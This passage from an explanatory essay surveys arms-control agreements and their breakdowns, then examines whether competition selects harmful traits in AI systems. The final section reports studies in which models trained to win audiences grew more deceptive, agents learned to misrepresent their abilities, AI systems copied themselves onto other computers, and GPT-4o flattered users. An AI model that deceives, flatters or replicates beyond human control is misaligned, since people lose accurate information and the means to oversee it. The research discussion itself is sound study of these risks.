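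The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump at first said this sounded like a good idea, but when the treaty ended he called for experts to negotiate a new and better one instead of extending it. A few days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

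This resembles an assurance game, but with poor verification. The United States and Russia both have warheads in storage and missiles with room to carry more, so either could deploy hundreds more warheads without building new missiles, and satellites would have trouble detecting them. The United States also wants a new treaty to cover China, which has built hundreds of new silos and put multiple warheads on some of its missiles. China has refused to negotiate limits while its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries.

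## Poison gas, germ weapons and landmines: bans under threat

Nuclear treaties have mostly limited how many weapons each side can deploy. Many governments have gone further with poison gas, germ weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, promising to do without them altogether. One of these promises mostly held in Europe through a world war, but another collapsed within a year of its first serious test.

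| Agreement | In force | What members gave up | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hague Declaration, 1899** | 1900 | Firing projectiles meant to spread poison gas | No checks |
| **Geneva Protocol, 1925** | 1928 | Using gas or germ weapons in war | No checks |
| **Biological Weapons Convention, 1972** | 26 March 1975 | Developing, making or keeping germ weapons | Complaints to the UN Security Council |
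| **Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993** | 29 April 1997 | Developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons | International inspectors |
| **Mine Ban Treaty, 1997** | 1 March 1999 | Using, making, keeping or transferring anti-personnel mines | Members' own reports and campaigners' research |
| **Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008** | 1 August 2010 | Using, making, keeping or transferring cluster munitions | Members' own reports and campaigners' research |

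### Gas in the First World War

The 1899 promise applied only in wars between countries that had made it, and it lapsed as soon as any other country joined the war. All the major powers ratified it except the United States and Japan. Those that ratified it gave up little, because no army relied on gas yet.

France used tear gas in August 1914, and on 22 April 1915 Germany released chlorine near Ypres in Belgium. German officials could argue that the declaration covered only projectiles, and this gas came from cylinders. The cloud opened a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line, but German commanders had treated the attack as an experiment and had few reserves ready to exploit the gap.

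The Allies soon gave their soldiers simple masks, and Britain released its own chlorine at Loos five months after Ypres. In places the wind blew it back over the British trenches. Both sides spent the rest of the war copying each other's gases and improving their masks. The usual estimate is that gas killed about 90,000 soldiers, roughly 1 per cent of the military dead. Neither side gained a lasting advantage from it.

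Gas was most effective in the first attack, in 1915, when nobody had a mask. Once every soldier had some protection, the payoff for being the only side to use it looked much smaller, which should have made the next ban easier to keep. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but let countries keep making it, and several members, including Britain and France, reserved the right to use it against anyone who used it first.

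### Why gas stayed off Europe's battlefields

Britain and Germany both had poison gas when the Second World War began, and Britain had given out about 38 million masks to its civilians. Nazi Germany murdered millions of people with gas in extermination camps. But the armies in Europe hardly used gas against each other, even when they were losing.

Fear of retaliation is the simplest explanation for why the Allies and Germany did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of a book by Marion Girard Dorsey, concludes that the Allies would have used gas only if the enemy had used it first. Italy gassed Ethiopians and Japan gassed Chinese troops, and neither had much reason to fear being gassed in return. The Allies also kept gas close to the fighting in case Germany used it first. In December 1943 German bombers sank an American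 ship at Bari, in Italy, that was secretly carrying mustard gas for this purpose. The leak killed dozens of people but did not start a gas war.

The threat of retaliation can't fully explain the restraint over gas, because it failed to prevent other kinds of attack. Legro's *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities. Governments had hoped to limit all three, and each side could retaliate. Restraint broke down for submarines and bombing within about a year, but held for gas.

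Legro's explanation is military culture, by which he means an armed service's settled beliefs about how to win wars. The German navy expected to win by sinking merchant ships with submarines, and the Royal Air Force expected to win by bombing the enemy's homeland, so each had plans and equipment ready when political leaders wanted to escalate. Neither the British nor the German army had built its plans around gas. Legro's later chapter, *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (2000), also gives some practical reasons why Germany did not use gas. Many of the newest gases were not ready when the war began, early victories with conventional weapons made gas seem less necessary, and raw materials later ran short.

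It is hard to tell military culture apart from good judgement. ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), an essay on a military history blog, argues that modern armies gave up gas because it doesn't work for them, just as they gave up bombing from zeppelins. Gas does little to trained soldiers with masks, and an army that wants to advance quickly has to cross the ground it has just poisoned. Perhaps the armies had learned from the last war, but military services didn't always do so. The Royal Air Force stayed committed to bombing even after a 1941 report found that, of the crews who thought they had attacked their target, only about a third had come within five miles of it.

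The political scientist Richard Price emphasises morality. In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995), he asks why people came to see gas as illegitimate when they accepted so many other new weapons. High explosives and flamethrowers also kill horribly, so cruelty alone doesn't explain the taboo. Price attributes much of it to particular historical events, including the 1899 promise, which governments made before they knew how gas would perform.

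A taboo on gas can matter even if few people would refuse on principle to use it. Ambitious officers avoid a disreputable weapon, so the army trains less with it and has fewer people arguing for it. A taboo also gives both sides an obvious place to stop. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that enemies can agree on "no gas" without talking, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom.

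Some evidence from the time suggests the taboo was weak by itself. In 1940 Britain planned to use gas on its own beaches if Germany invaded, which would have broken its promise not to use gas first. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gassing German cities and dismissed moral objections as absurd. The chiefs advised against it because they thought Germany would retaliate and that gas would not be decisive.

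Ordinary soldiers may have been more attached to the rule against using gas first than Churchill was. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* analyses a 1944 survey of a representative sample of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii. Very few opposed gas altogether, and up to 91 per cent supported using it against Japan, but only 24 per cent wanted to use it first, while 67 per cent wanted it only for retaliation. About three-quarters of the supporters still accepted the rule, even in a brutal war against a country that had already used gas on others.

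Most of these explanations fit Germany in 1945 poorly, because it had nerve gases that the Allies lacked and was losing anyway. But German experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had nerve gases too, and by then Allied bombers could reach almost any German city, while Germany's own air force had little chance of delivering a large attack. Fear of retaliation and the limited usefulness of gas were probably the main reasons it wasn't used. The taboo helped by keeping armies unprepared for gas warfare and by keeping the distinction between gas and other weapons clear. If either side had expected gas to win the war for whoever used it first, it would probably have used it.

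### Inspectors, and what they couldn't prevent

Iraq used gas against Iran for much of their war in the 1980s, although both countries belonged to the Geneva Protocol. It also killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with gas at Halabja in March 1988. Iraq was struggling against a larger enemy that was poorly protected against gas and had little ability to retaliate with it. Other governments did very little to punish Iraq.

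The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went much further than the earlier promises, because members had to declare and destroy their gas and let inspectors check that they had done so. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that members had declared.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared only part of its chemical weapons programme, and investigators later found that its forces went on to use both nerve gas and chlorine. Price (2013) had argued that the Damascus attack strengthened the taboo, because both sides in the civil war denied responsibility and governments around the world were outraged. That was a reasonable view in October 2013, before the later attacks. But a government that denies using a weapon accepts only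 that using it is shameful, and may still think the military gain is worth the shame.

Russia and Ukraine both belong to the convention. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using a choking gas against Ukrainian soldiers, and Russia denied it. Inspectors' laboratories also found tear gas in samples from a Ukrainian trench. The convention bans tear gas as a weapon of war. The reported use of gas is serious, but much smaller in scale than the gas attacks of the First World War.

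### Why the United States gave up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up germ weapons and keep only defensive research, such as work on vaccines. The decision did not depend on what the Soviet Union did. Opponents of the hydrogen bomb had wanted the same sort of unconditional decision twenty years earlier, but the president at the time refused.

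Giving up germ weapons was a much easier decision. They were slow and unpredictable, they could harm the army that used them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some ability to retaliate in kind, but had little support elsewhere in the government.

The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who lobbied for the decision, made another argument. Few countries can afford to build nuclear weapons. If American scientists showed that germs could kill as many people for much less money, they would mainly help countries that were far weaker than the United States. The leader in an arms race usually keeps going for fear that others will catch up, but in this case continuing the research could have helped them do so.

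The United States destroyed its germ weapons over the next few years and, with Britain and the Soviet Union, helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union had long opposed inspections on its territory, and the treaty didn't require any. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation. Western governments accepted this partly because they thought the weapons were hardly worth cheating for.

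### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. Around the time it joined the treaty, its leaders decided to expand the programme and hid much of the new work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines. By the 1980s the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

Historians have suggested several reasons. Prominent Soviet biologists warned that the country was falling behind the West in genetics, and military money was a good way to pay for catching up. Many officials also assumed that the American renunciation was a trick. American intelligence may have encouraged this suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has described an operation in which a double agent fed Moscow false reports that the United States was secretly continuing its work. If Soviet leaders believed the reports, they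 thought they were competing with an American programme that had in fact ended.

It's hard to know whether inspections would have changed this. If Soviet leaders expanded the programme only because they thought the United States was cheating, they were in an assurance game, and proof that the American laboratories had stopped might have satisfied them. If they wanted the weapons anyway, inspections could at most have made cheating riskier.

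In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax. At least 66 died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and repeated this when the United States asked about the outbreak in 1980. The American government consulted Meselson, who thought the explanation was plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city and worked out where the victims had been just before they fell ill. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line.

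Other governments learned about the wider programme mainly from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described its work. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued in violation of the treaty, and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. That was thirteen years after the deaths and seventeen after the treaty took effect. Scientists exposed the illegal CFC production in China sooner, in about six years, because the atmosphere carried the evidence across borders. A germ weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine factory and may release nothing unless there is an accident.

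Russia agreed in 1992 to let American and British experts visit suspected sites, but the visits ended within a few years, and the experts never entered the main military laboratories. The treaty's members then spent years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would be too weak to catch cheats but could expose the secrets of American companies and defensive laboratories.

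The Soviet Union ran a secret germ weapons programme despite the treaty, as opponents of unilateral restraint had warned it would. This seems to have done the United States very little military harm, because American nuclear weapons deterred an attack whether or not the country had germ weapons of its own. A secret programme also could not deter anyone, because a threat works only if the enemy knows about it. The known victims were Soviet citizens. Everyone else faced some risk of a much worse accident, and the treaty did little to reduce that risk.

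### What the mine and cluster munition bans achieved

Mines are a harder case because they are useful to the governments that feel most threatened. An anti-personnel mine is cheap and needs nobody to fire it, so it helps a small army defend a long border against a larger one. The same features make it dangerous for decades. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) explains that a mine can kill whoever sets it off, whether a soldier or a child.

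Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how the landmine ban came about. UN talks in the mid-1990s had produced only modest limits, because every state had to agree. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

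Going ahead without the countries that would not join made a strict treaty possible. But its members promised never to use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", even against an enemy that used them. Unlike the ozone treaty, the mine ban had no trade limits to put pressure on outsiders, so it relied on shame.

The treaty still achieved a great deal. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual survey, reports that 94 members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. In 2025 only 12 countries outside the treaty were still on the survey's list of producers, and most of them were not known to be making any. The survey recorded about 25 casualties a day from mines and other leftover explosives in 1999, and about 9 a day in 2013. Some of that fall must be due to wars ending in countries such as Angola, but clearing mines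 and destroying stocks probably helped too.

The trend has since reversed, with about 19 casualties a day in 2025. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) and Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) report the figures from the campaign's 2026 survey.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Killed or injured** | 6,279 | 6,929 |
| **Killed** | 1,945 | 1,955 |
| **Injured** | 4,325 | 4,930 |
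| **Civilian share** | 90% | 84% |
| **Casualties in Myanmar** | 2,029 | 1,891 |
| **Casualties in Syria** | 1,015 | 1,602 |

These are minimum figures, and the researchers could not tell whether a few of the people had survived. Half of the civilian casualties in 2025 were children. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which belongs to the treaty, together accounted for about half of all casualties. In Syria, many of the victims were people returning home after the fall of the Assad government.

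The totals also include casualties from unexploded shells and home-made mines, so they are only a rough measure of how well the ban is working. Casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines are more relevant, and Landmine Monitor found that these tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540. It is less clear how many places still have mines in the ground. The count of affected states and other areas fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in the 2025 survey, but *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the mine-clearance charity MAG, gives a new figure of at least 65, including suspected cases.

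Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many small explosives over a wide area. Some of these fail to explode and then act much like mines. The 2008 convention copied the approach of the mine ban, and by the end of 2023 its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, which contained about 179 million small explosives. But Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023. Campaigners counted at least 1,172 cluster munition casualties worldwide in 2022, about 95 per cent of them civilians, and at least 314 in 2024.

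Cheating is easier to notice with mines than with germ weapons, because mines stay in the ground and the injured go to hospital. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines does most of the monitoring from public information, and stresses that its survey is not a formal inspection system. The campaign can expose violations but can't punish them. Greece was required to destroy its stored mines by March 2008 and Ukraine by June 2010, but both still had some in late 2025.

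### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania became the first country to leave either treaty when it withdrew from the cluster munitions convention on 6 March 2025, saying that it needed every available means of defence against Russia. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, no humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members. The mine ban now has 162 members, including Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga, which joined recently.

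All five countries border Russia, Poland and Lithuania through its Kaliningrad territory, and all cited the threat from Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Their governments now thought they were more likely to have to fight Russia, and so stood to lose more by keeping their promise to give up mines. None had discovered that another member was cheating, and Russia had never made that promise.

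The military value of anti-personnel mines to them is disputed. Russian minefields did a lot to stop Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, but many of those mines were anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows. Anti-personnel mines make a minefield harder to clear because they endanger the soldiers removing the anti-vehicle mines. This helps the defender, but less than having minefields at all. A 1996 study for the International Committee of the Red Cross found little evidence that anti-personnel mines had ever decided a war.

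UN officials and many delegations criticised the withdrawals, and Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that at least 80,000 Europeans signed a petition against them. The critics worry about civilians in the five countries and about the example the withdrawals set for other countries. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued that leaving would weaken the stigma against mines and make it easier for armies elsewhere to use them again. But Norway's border with Russia is short, remote and mostly Arctic, so Norway probably gives up less by staying than Finland would, whose border is more than 1,300 kilometres long.

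Ukraine is in a more desperate position than any of these countries. According to Global Rift, its foreign ministry said that Russia's mass use of mines had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) reports that military analysts thought leaving the treaty could help Ukraine slow Russian advances. President Zelensky signed a decree to withdraw on 29 June 2025. But the treaty's drafters wanted the ban to hold in situations like Ukraine's, so a member that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends.

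On 21 July Ukraine announced that it would instead suspend the treaty until the end of the war. Human Rights Watch calls this unlawful because members cannot set the ban aside during a conflict. Canada has also said the treaty doesn't allow suspension, and several states sent objections to the UN. The objections have had little visible effect. The campaign's 2025 survey described increasing signs that Ukraine was using anti-personnel mines, and the 2026 survey found that it had used them. Other members would find it hard to punish a country for defending itself against an invader that uses far more mines. The United States had already announced transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in November 2024.

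Mines, mainly Russia's, will endanger Ukrainians for a long time. Mines and unexploded weapons may affect about 132,000 square kilometres of Ukraine, more than a fifth of its territory. In 2024 the members of the Mine Ban Treaty together declared about 1,115 square kilometres safe, mostly by surveying land and finding no evidence of mines. At that rate, declaring all the affected land in Ukraine safe would take nearly 120 years.

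Poland and Finland plan to make millions of mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining the treaty in 2012 and now wants to buy about as many new ones. Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) reports that the army expects to spend around €100 million and hopes production will start in 2028. About half a dozen Finnish companies could make the mines. Once they do, some will have a commercial reason to oppose rejoining the ban.

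A minefield inside Finland can't cross the border, so it should threaten Russia much less than tanks or missiles would. It resembles Jervis's example of a householder who bars the windows. Even so, Russia's ambassador in Helsinki said Russia would take steps to protect itself in view of Finland's militarisation and its exit from the treaty, according to a Russian state media report (Belkin 2026, *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин на 100 млн евро*).

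## Which traits competition selects in AI systems

Competition can change how AI systems behave as well as how many people use them, because the systems behave very differently from one another and developers keep replacing them with new versions. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will tend to favour systems with dangerous traits.

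### Hendrycks's argument

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Members of a population must differ from one another (variation), new members must resemble the ones they came from (heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention), and the differences must affect how many copies or descendants each member leaves (differential fitness).

Selection does not require genes, and Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example. Chrome attracted users with features that older browsers lacked, rivals imitated it, and Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with a browser that uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

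AI systems also meet the conditions for selection. Developers build a variety of systems for different users. They reuse code, data and designs from earlier versions, and they copy what succeeds and drop what fails.

Hendrycks argues, much as Schmookler and Dafoe did about earlier technologies, that companies and armed forces will choose whatever helps them beat their rivals. He expects them to hand more decisions to AI systems over time and to check the results less, because checking is slow and may turn up no mistakes for months. If an AI has successfully followed a company's detailed instructions for advertisements for a year, the company may simply tell it to design the next campaign.

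The last premise is that this kind of selection favours selfishness. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system, or others like it, at someone else's expense, whether or not the system intends anything. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, because their mother is then ready to mate sooner and he can father cubs of his own.

Suppose one company instructs its AI never to break the law, and another instructs its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second company's AI has more options, so it does better whenever breaking the law is profitable and nobody notices. A system that a business can't easily switch off will also tend to last longer, and a system that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful.

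Evolution also produces cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that cooperation would protect people. Animals often help relatives, or others who can return the favour. AI systems would resemble each other more than they resemble us, and systems much more capable than us might gain little from our help. This part of the argument is about future systems, while the example of the two companies could apply to fairly ordinary software.

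Hendrycks concludes that natural selection among AI systems is certain and only its strength is uncertain. But Lewontin's conditions guarantee only that some traits will spread, not which ones.

### Why dogs are gentle

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing, and this selection has made most dogs gentle.

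In the wild, nobody chooses which animals reproduce, and an animal that grabs food and avoids danger usually has more offspring. Boudry and Friederich call this blind selection. Hendrycks's evidence that selection favors selfishness comes from lions, cuckoos and parasites, which all evolved through blind selection, whereas people decide which AI systems to build, release and copy.

The difference between AI development and typical natural selection is arguably a matter of degree. AI development meets the minimum conditions for natural selection but is quite far from the typical case, because developers make large, planned changes and borrow ideas from rivals, while most animals inherit small random changes from their parents. Deliberate selection by humans, as in domestication, doesn't guarantee safety either, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army may want a lethal AI.

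Competition between companies need not make products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed Pan Am's poor security, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) extends the argument to states, saying that a government might want killer robots, but not ones that would turn on their own side.

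Aviation is a good comparison for harms that customers suffer and can see, because plane crashes are public, they kill passengers, and investigators usually find the cause. Leaded petrol, which sold for decades, is a better comparison for harms to outsiders. An AI that misleads regulators on its owner's behalf could be perfectly obedient, so its owner would have no reason to breed out the deception. The domestication reply is therefore much stronger for AI systems that defy their owners than for systems that serve their owners at other people's expense. Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly enough to cover both.

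Hendrycks anticipated the objection about breeding. A company under pressure, he argues, selects the AI that keeps it in business, which may not be the one it would prefer. If it breeds out a trait that helps systems succeed, a rival can leave the trait in. He thinks this differs so little from natural selection that the distinction isn't useful. Boudry and Friederich reply that he can define natural selection that broadly, but he can't then assume that bred systems will have the traits of wild animals. They seem right about that, but Hendrycks is right that a developer's good intentions matter less if its customers reward something else.

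They also disagree about deception. An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its bad traits. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. If selfishness built up gradually, designers would have to miss it in generation after generation.

That is a fair reply to the idea of deliberate hiding, but deception can also spread without a motive. If buyers judge by appearances, they will copy the systems that look best, and some of those will look good because they mislead people. Boudry and Friederich mention a similar problem with plant breeders who didn't understand genetics and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

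### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, criticized Hendrycks for reaching an extreme conclusion without a formal model, although biology and economics have many suitable ones. Cowen wanted a model to assume that, at least at first, people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them. He also wanted it to assume that people can use contracts or other incentives to make an AI's work serve their interests, and can stop investing in systems that don't do the work.

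Even a very simple model shows why these assumptions matter. Suppose an honest AI system leaves one copy of itself in each round of development. A deceptive one leaves 1 + *g* copies if its users don't notice the deception, and none if they do. If *q* is the chance that they notice, the deceptive system spreads when

(1 − *q*)(1 + *g*) > 1,

which is the same as *q* < *g*/(1 + *g*). If deception brings a 10 per cent advantage, users can stop it from spreading by noticing it slightly more than 9 per cent of the time. If they never notice, deceptive systems grow from 1 per cent of the total to more than half in about 50 rounds.

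In this model, buyers don't need to be very observant if they punish deception severely. But users who notice deception and don't mind, perhaps because someone else is the victim, have the same effect as users who never notice. Cowen's assumption that people will choose systems that please them is only partly reassuring, because people also like being flattered.

### Evolvable AI

In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels suggest that AI systems that can evolve may appear soon. In the abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

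The researchers worry that AI breeding could turn into an ecosystem. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* (2026) summarises their comparison with antibiotics. A drug that kills almost all the bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply, and imperfect controls on copying would similarly favour AI systems that can get around them. AI could also evolve much faster than bacteria, because a system could pass on what it had learned and design improvements into its successors. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, the researchers want "absolute and complete" central human control over AI reproduction. That would be a big change, since some developers already publish models that anyone can download and copy.

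Boudry welcomed the distinction, which closely matches his own, but *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) gives his view that the dangerous scenario is further away than they suggest. Many of their examples are current techniques in which developers generate variations of a model or its instructions and keep the best. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry classes these as domestication because people set the tests and control the copying at every stage. He then sent PNAS a shorter version of his criticisms.

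Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even while people stay in control. Developers have to judge a complex AI by its behaviour, and tests can miss rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 100,000 uses has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests, but it would happen about ten times a day in a product with a million daily uses.

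They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but think the abilities make an uncontrolled ecosystem possible. Copies can evolve only if they vary in ways that affect their success. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses, for example, spread without mutating.

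Boudry and Friederich add that a very capable AI would probably design its successors rather than leave them to blind selection. If so, natural selection might matter less, but people would still have lost control over which systems exist.

Müller and colleagues argue that governments should act before the danger is certain, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. To act early, governments still need to know what to regulate. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators need measurable criteria for deciding when an AI system has become evolvable enough to need special controls.

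The dispute is largely about whether buyers can see harmful traits and care about them, and whether people keep control over which systems get copied. Most of the direct evidence so far is about the first question.

### Training models to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models that anyone can download, Qwen and Llama, to win customers, votes and attention. Each model wrote sales pitches from real Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from real news articles.

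For each item, the model wrote two messages. Another language model played an audience of twenty people with different personalities, who commented on the messages and chose between them. El and Zou trained the first model to write more like the majority's choice. In one version of the training, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the model to stay truthful.

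The table shows results for models trained with text feedback, tested on items they hadn't seen. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, so 50 per cent is a tie. The other columns give the share of messages, before and after training, in which GPT-4o found the harmful trait.

| Task and harmful trait | Qwen's win rate | Qwen's harmful messages | Llama's win rate | Llama's harmful messages |
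|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales: misrepresentation** | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| **Elections: disinformation** | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| **Elections: populism** | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| **Social media: disinformation** | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| **Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour** | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

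The models got better at winning, and harmful messages became more common in nine of the ten comparisons. In one sales pitch, the trained model wrote that a watch case was silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing, it gave the death toll as 80 when the article had reported at least 78. Counting populism as a harm is debatable. El and Zou count it because it often oversimplifies issues and divides people, though they accept that it can express genuine public feeling.

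Some of the increases are less certain than they look. Llama's misrepresentation in sales rose by 14 per cent, but that is only about three more pitches in every thousand. The whole increase came from one of GPT-4o's three gradings of the pitches. In the other two, the trained and untrained models scored the same. The abstract also pairs this 14 per cent rise with a 6.3-point gain in sales that came from a different training method. The near-tripling of Qwen's social media disinformation is much clearer, and appeared in all three gradings.

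The harms also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, income and other demographic details. The models again became more persuasive, and misrepresentation and populism still rose on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou tested one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. This is close to the simulated result, so the sales gain wasn't just a quirk of the artificial audience. It doesn't show that people reward deception, because three extra deceptive pitches per thousand can't explain most of a win rate six points above 50 per cent. The deception looks more like a side effect of learning to write persuasively.

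The simulated customers also had no way to check the pitches against the facts, so *q* in the simple model was close to zero. Real customers can return a watch case that isn't silicone or leave a bad review, and El and Zou suggest that training on real people's reactions might therefore reduce the problem. Some of the change could also have come from the extra training itself, since the main comparison was with models that hadn't received it.

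Developers can block some of this training. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models, the company's system rejected the job because it involved elections. They found no similar restriction for sales or social media.

### When AI agents can go bankrupt

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) simulated markets where AI agents could go bankrupt, whereas nothing in El and Zou's experiment went out of business. Each market had 20 agents, all using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but with different written instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic question and earned 100 units for any answer.

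In one market, agents paid 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid nothing for wrong answers but 1 for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one that had a rewritten version of a highly profitable agent's instructions.

An agent in the first market had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent while instructions such as "Double-check your calculations" spread. In the second market, agents wrote an average of 309 tokens at the start. An agent that wrote that many lost 209 a round and went bankrupt in its fifth round. The instructions that spread in this market were to answer without showing any working. Average length fell to 160 tokens and accuracy fell to 10 per cent.

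Nobody told the agents the rules or how they were doing, and they had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have been scheming. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they removed agents at random, and accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. Rewriting the instructions may therefore have improved accuracy a little by itself, but it can't explain the collapse in the second market.

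This supports Boudry and Friederich's point that buyers who punish errors can get accurate AI. It also supports Hendrycks's point that competition can produce a trait nobody wanted. The agents became inaccurate because working through a problem takes more tokens, so selecting for short answers also selected against careful ones. Few real customers would keep paying for arithmetic that was wrong nine times out of ten. But a similar decline could go unnoticed in work that customers can't check, and most AI companies have a reason to save tokens.

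Other experiments reviewed by Pilgrim and colleagues also had mixed results. In one, agents bid for contracts and could rewrite their own instructions. They learned to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts. In another, Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game about giving to others, and kept the top half after each generation. Agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, while those that used GPT-4o became less so. The same method of selection can therefore have opposite effects on different models, and the effect seems to depend a lot on how developers have already trained the model.

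### Flattery and attention

Companies often remove harmful traits that people notice in real products. Boudry observes that they hurry to fix chatbots that encourage suicide or urge a user to leave their spouse. He also notes that some users complain when chatbots are so cautious that they are boring, so customers don't always push companies towards safety.

Flattery is harder to remove because users may like it. Hendrycks predicted that training AI on human approval would reward it for telling people what they already believe, and Pilgrim and colleagues cite later research finding that such training can produce flattery at the expense of accuracy. Features that hold users' attention create a similar problem. Hendrycks points to companies that copied TikTok's short videos, which users can easily see are addictive but may still struggle to resist.

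In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. The company later said that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that people who tried the update before its full release had seemed to like it. Users' approval had favoured the flattery, but it was so obvious that it drew complaints, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Milder flattery that users enjoyed without noticing would probably have lasted longer.

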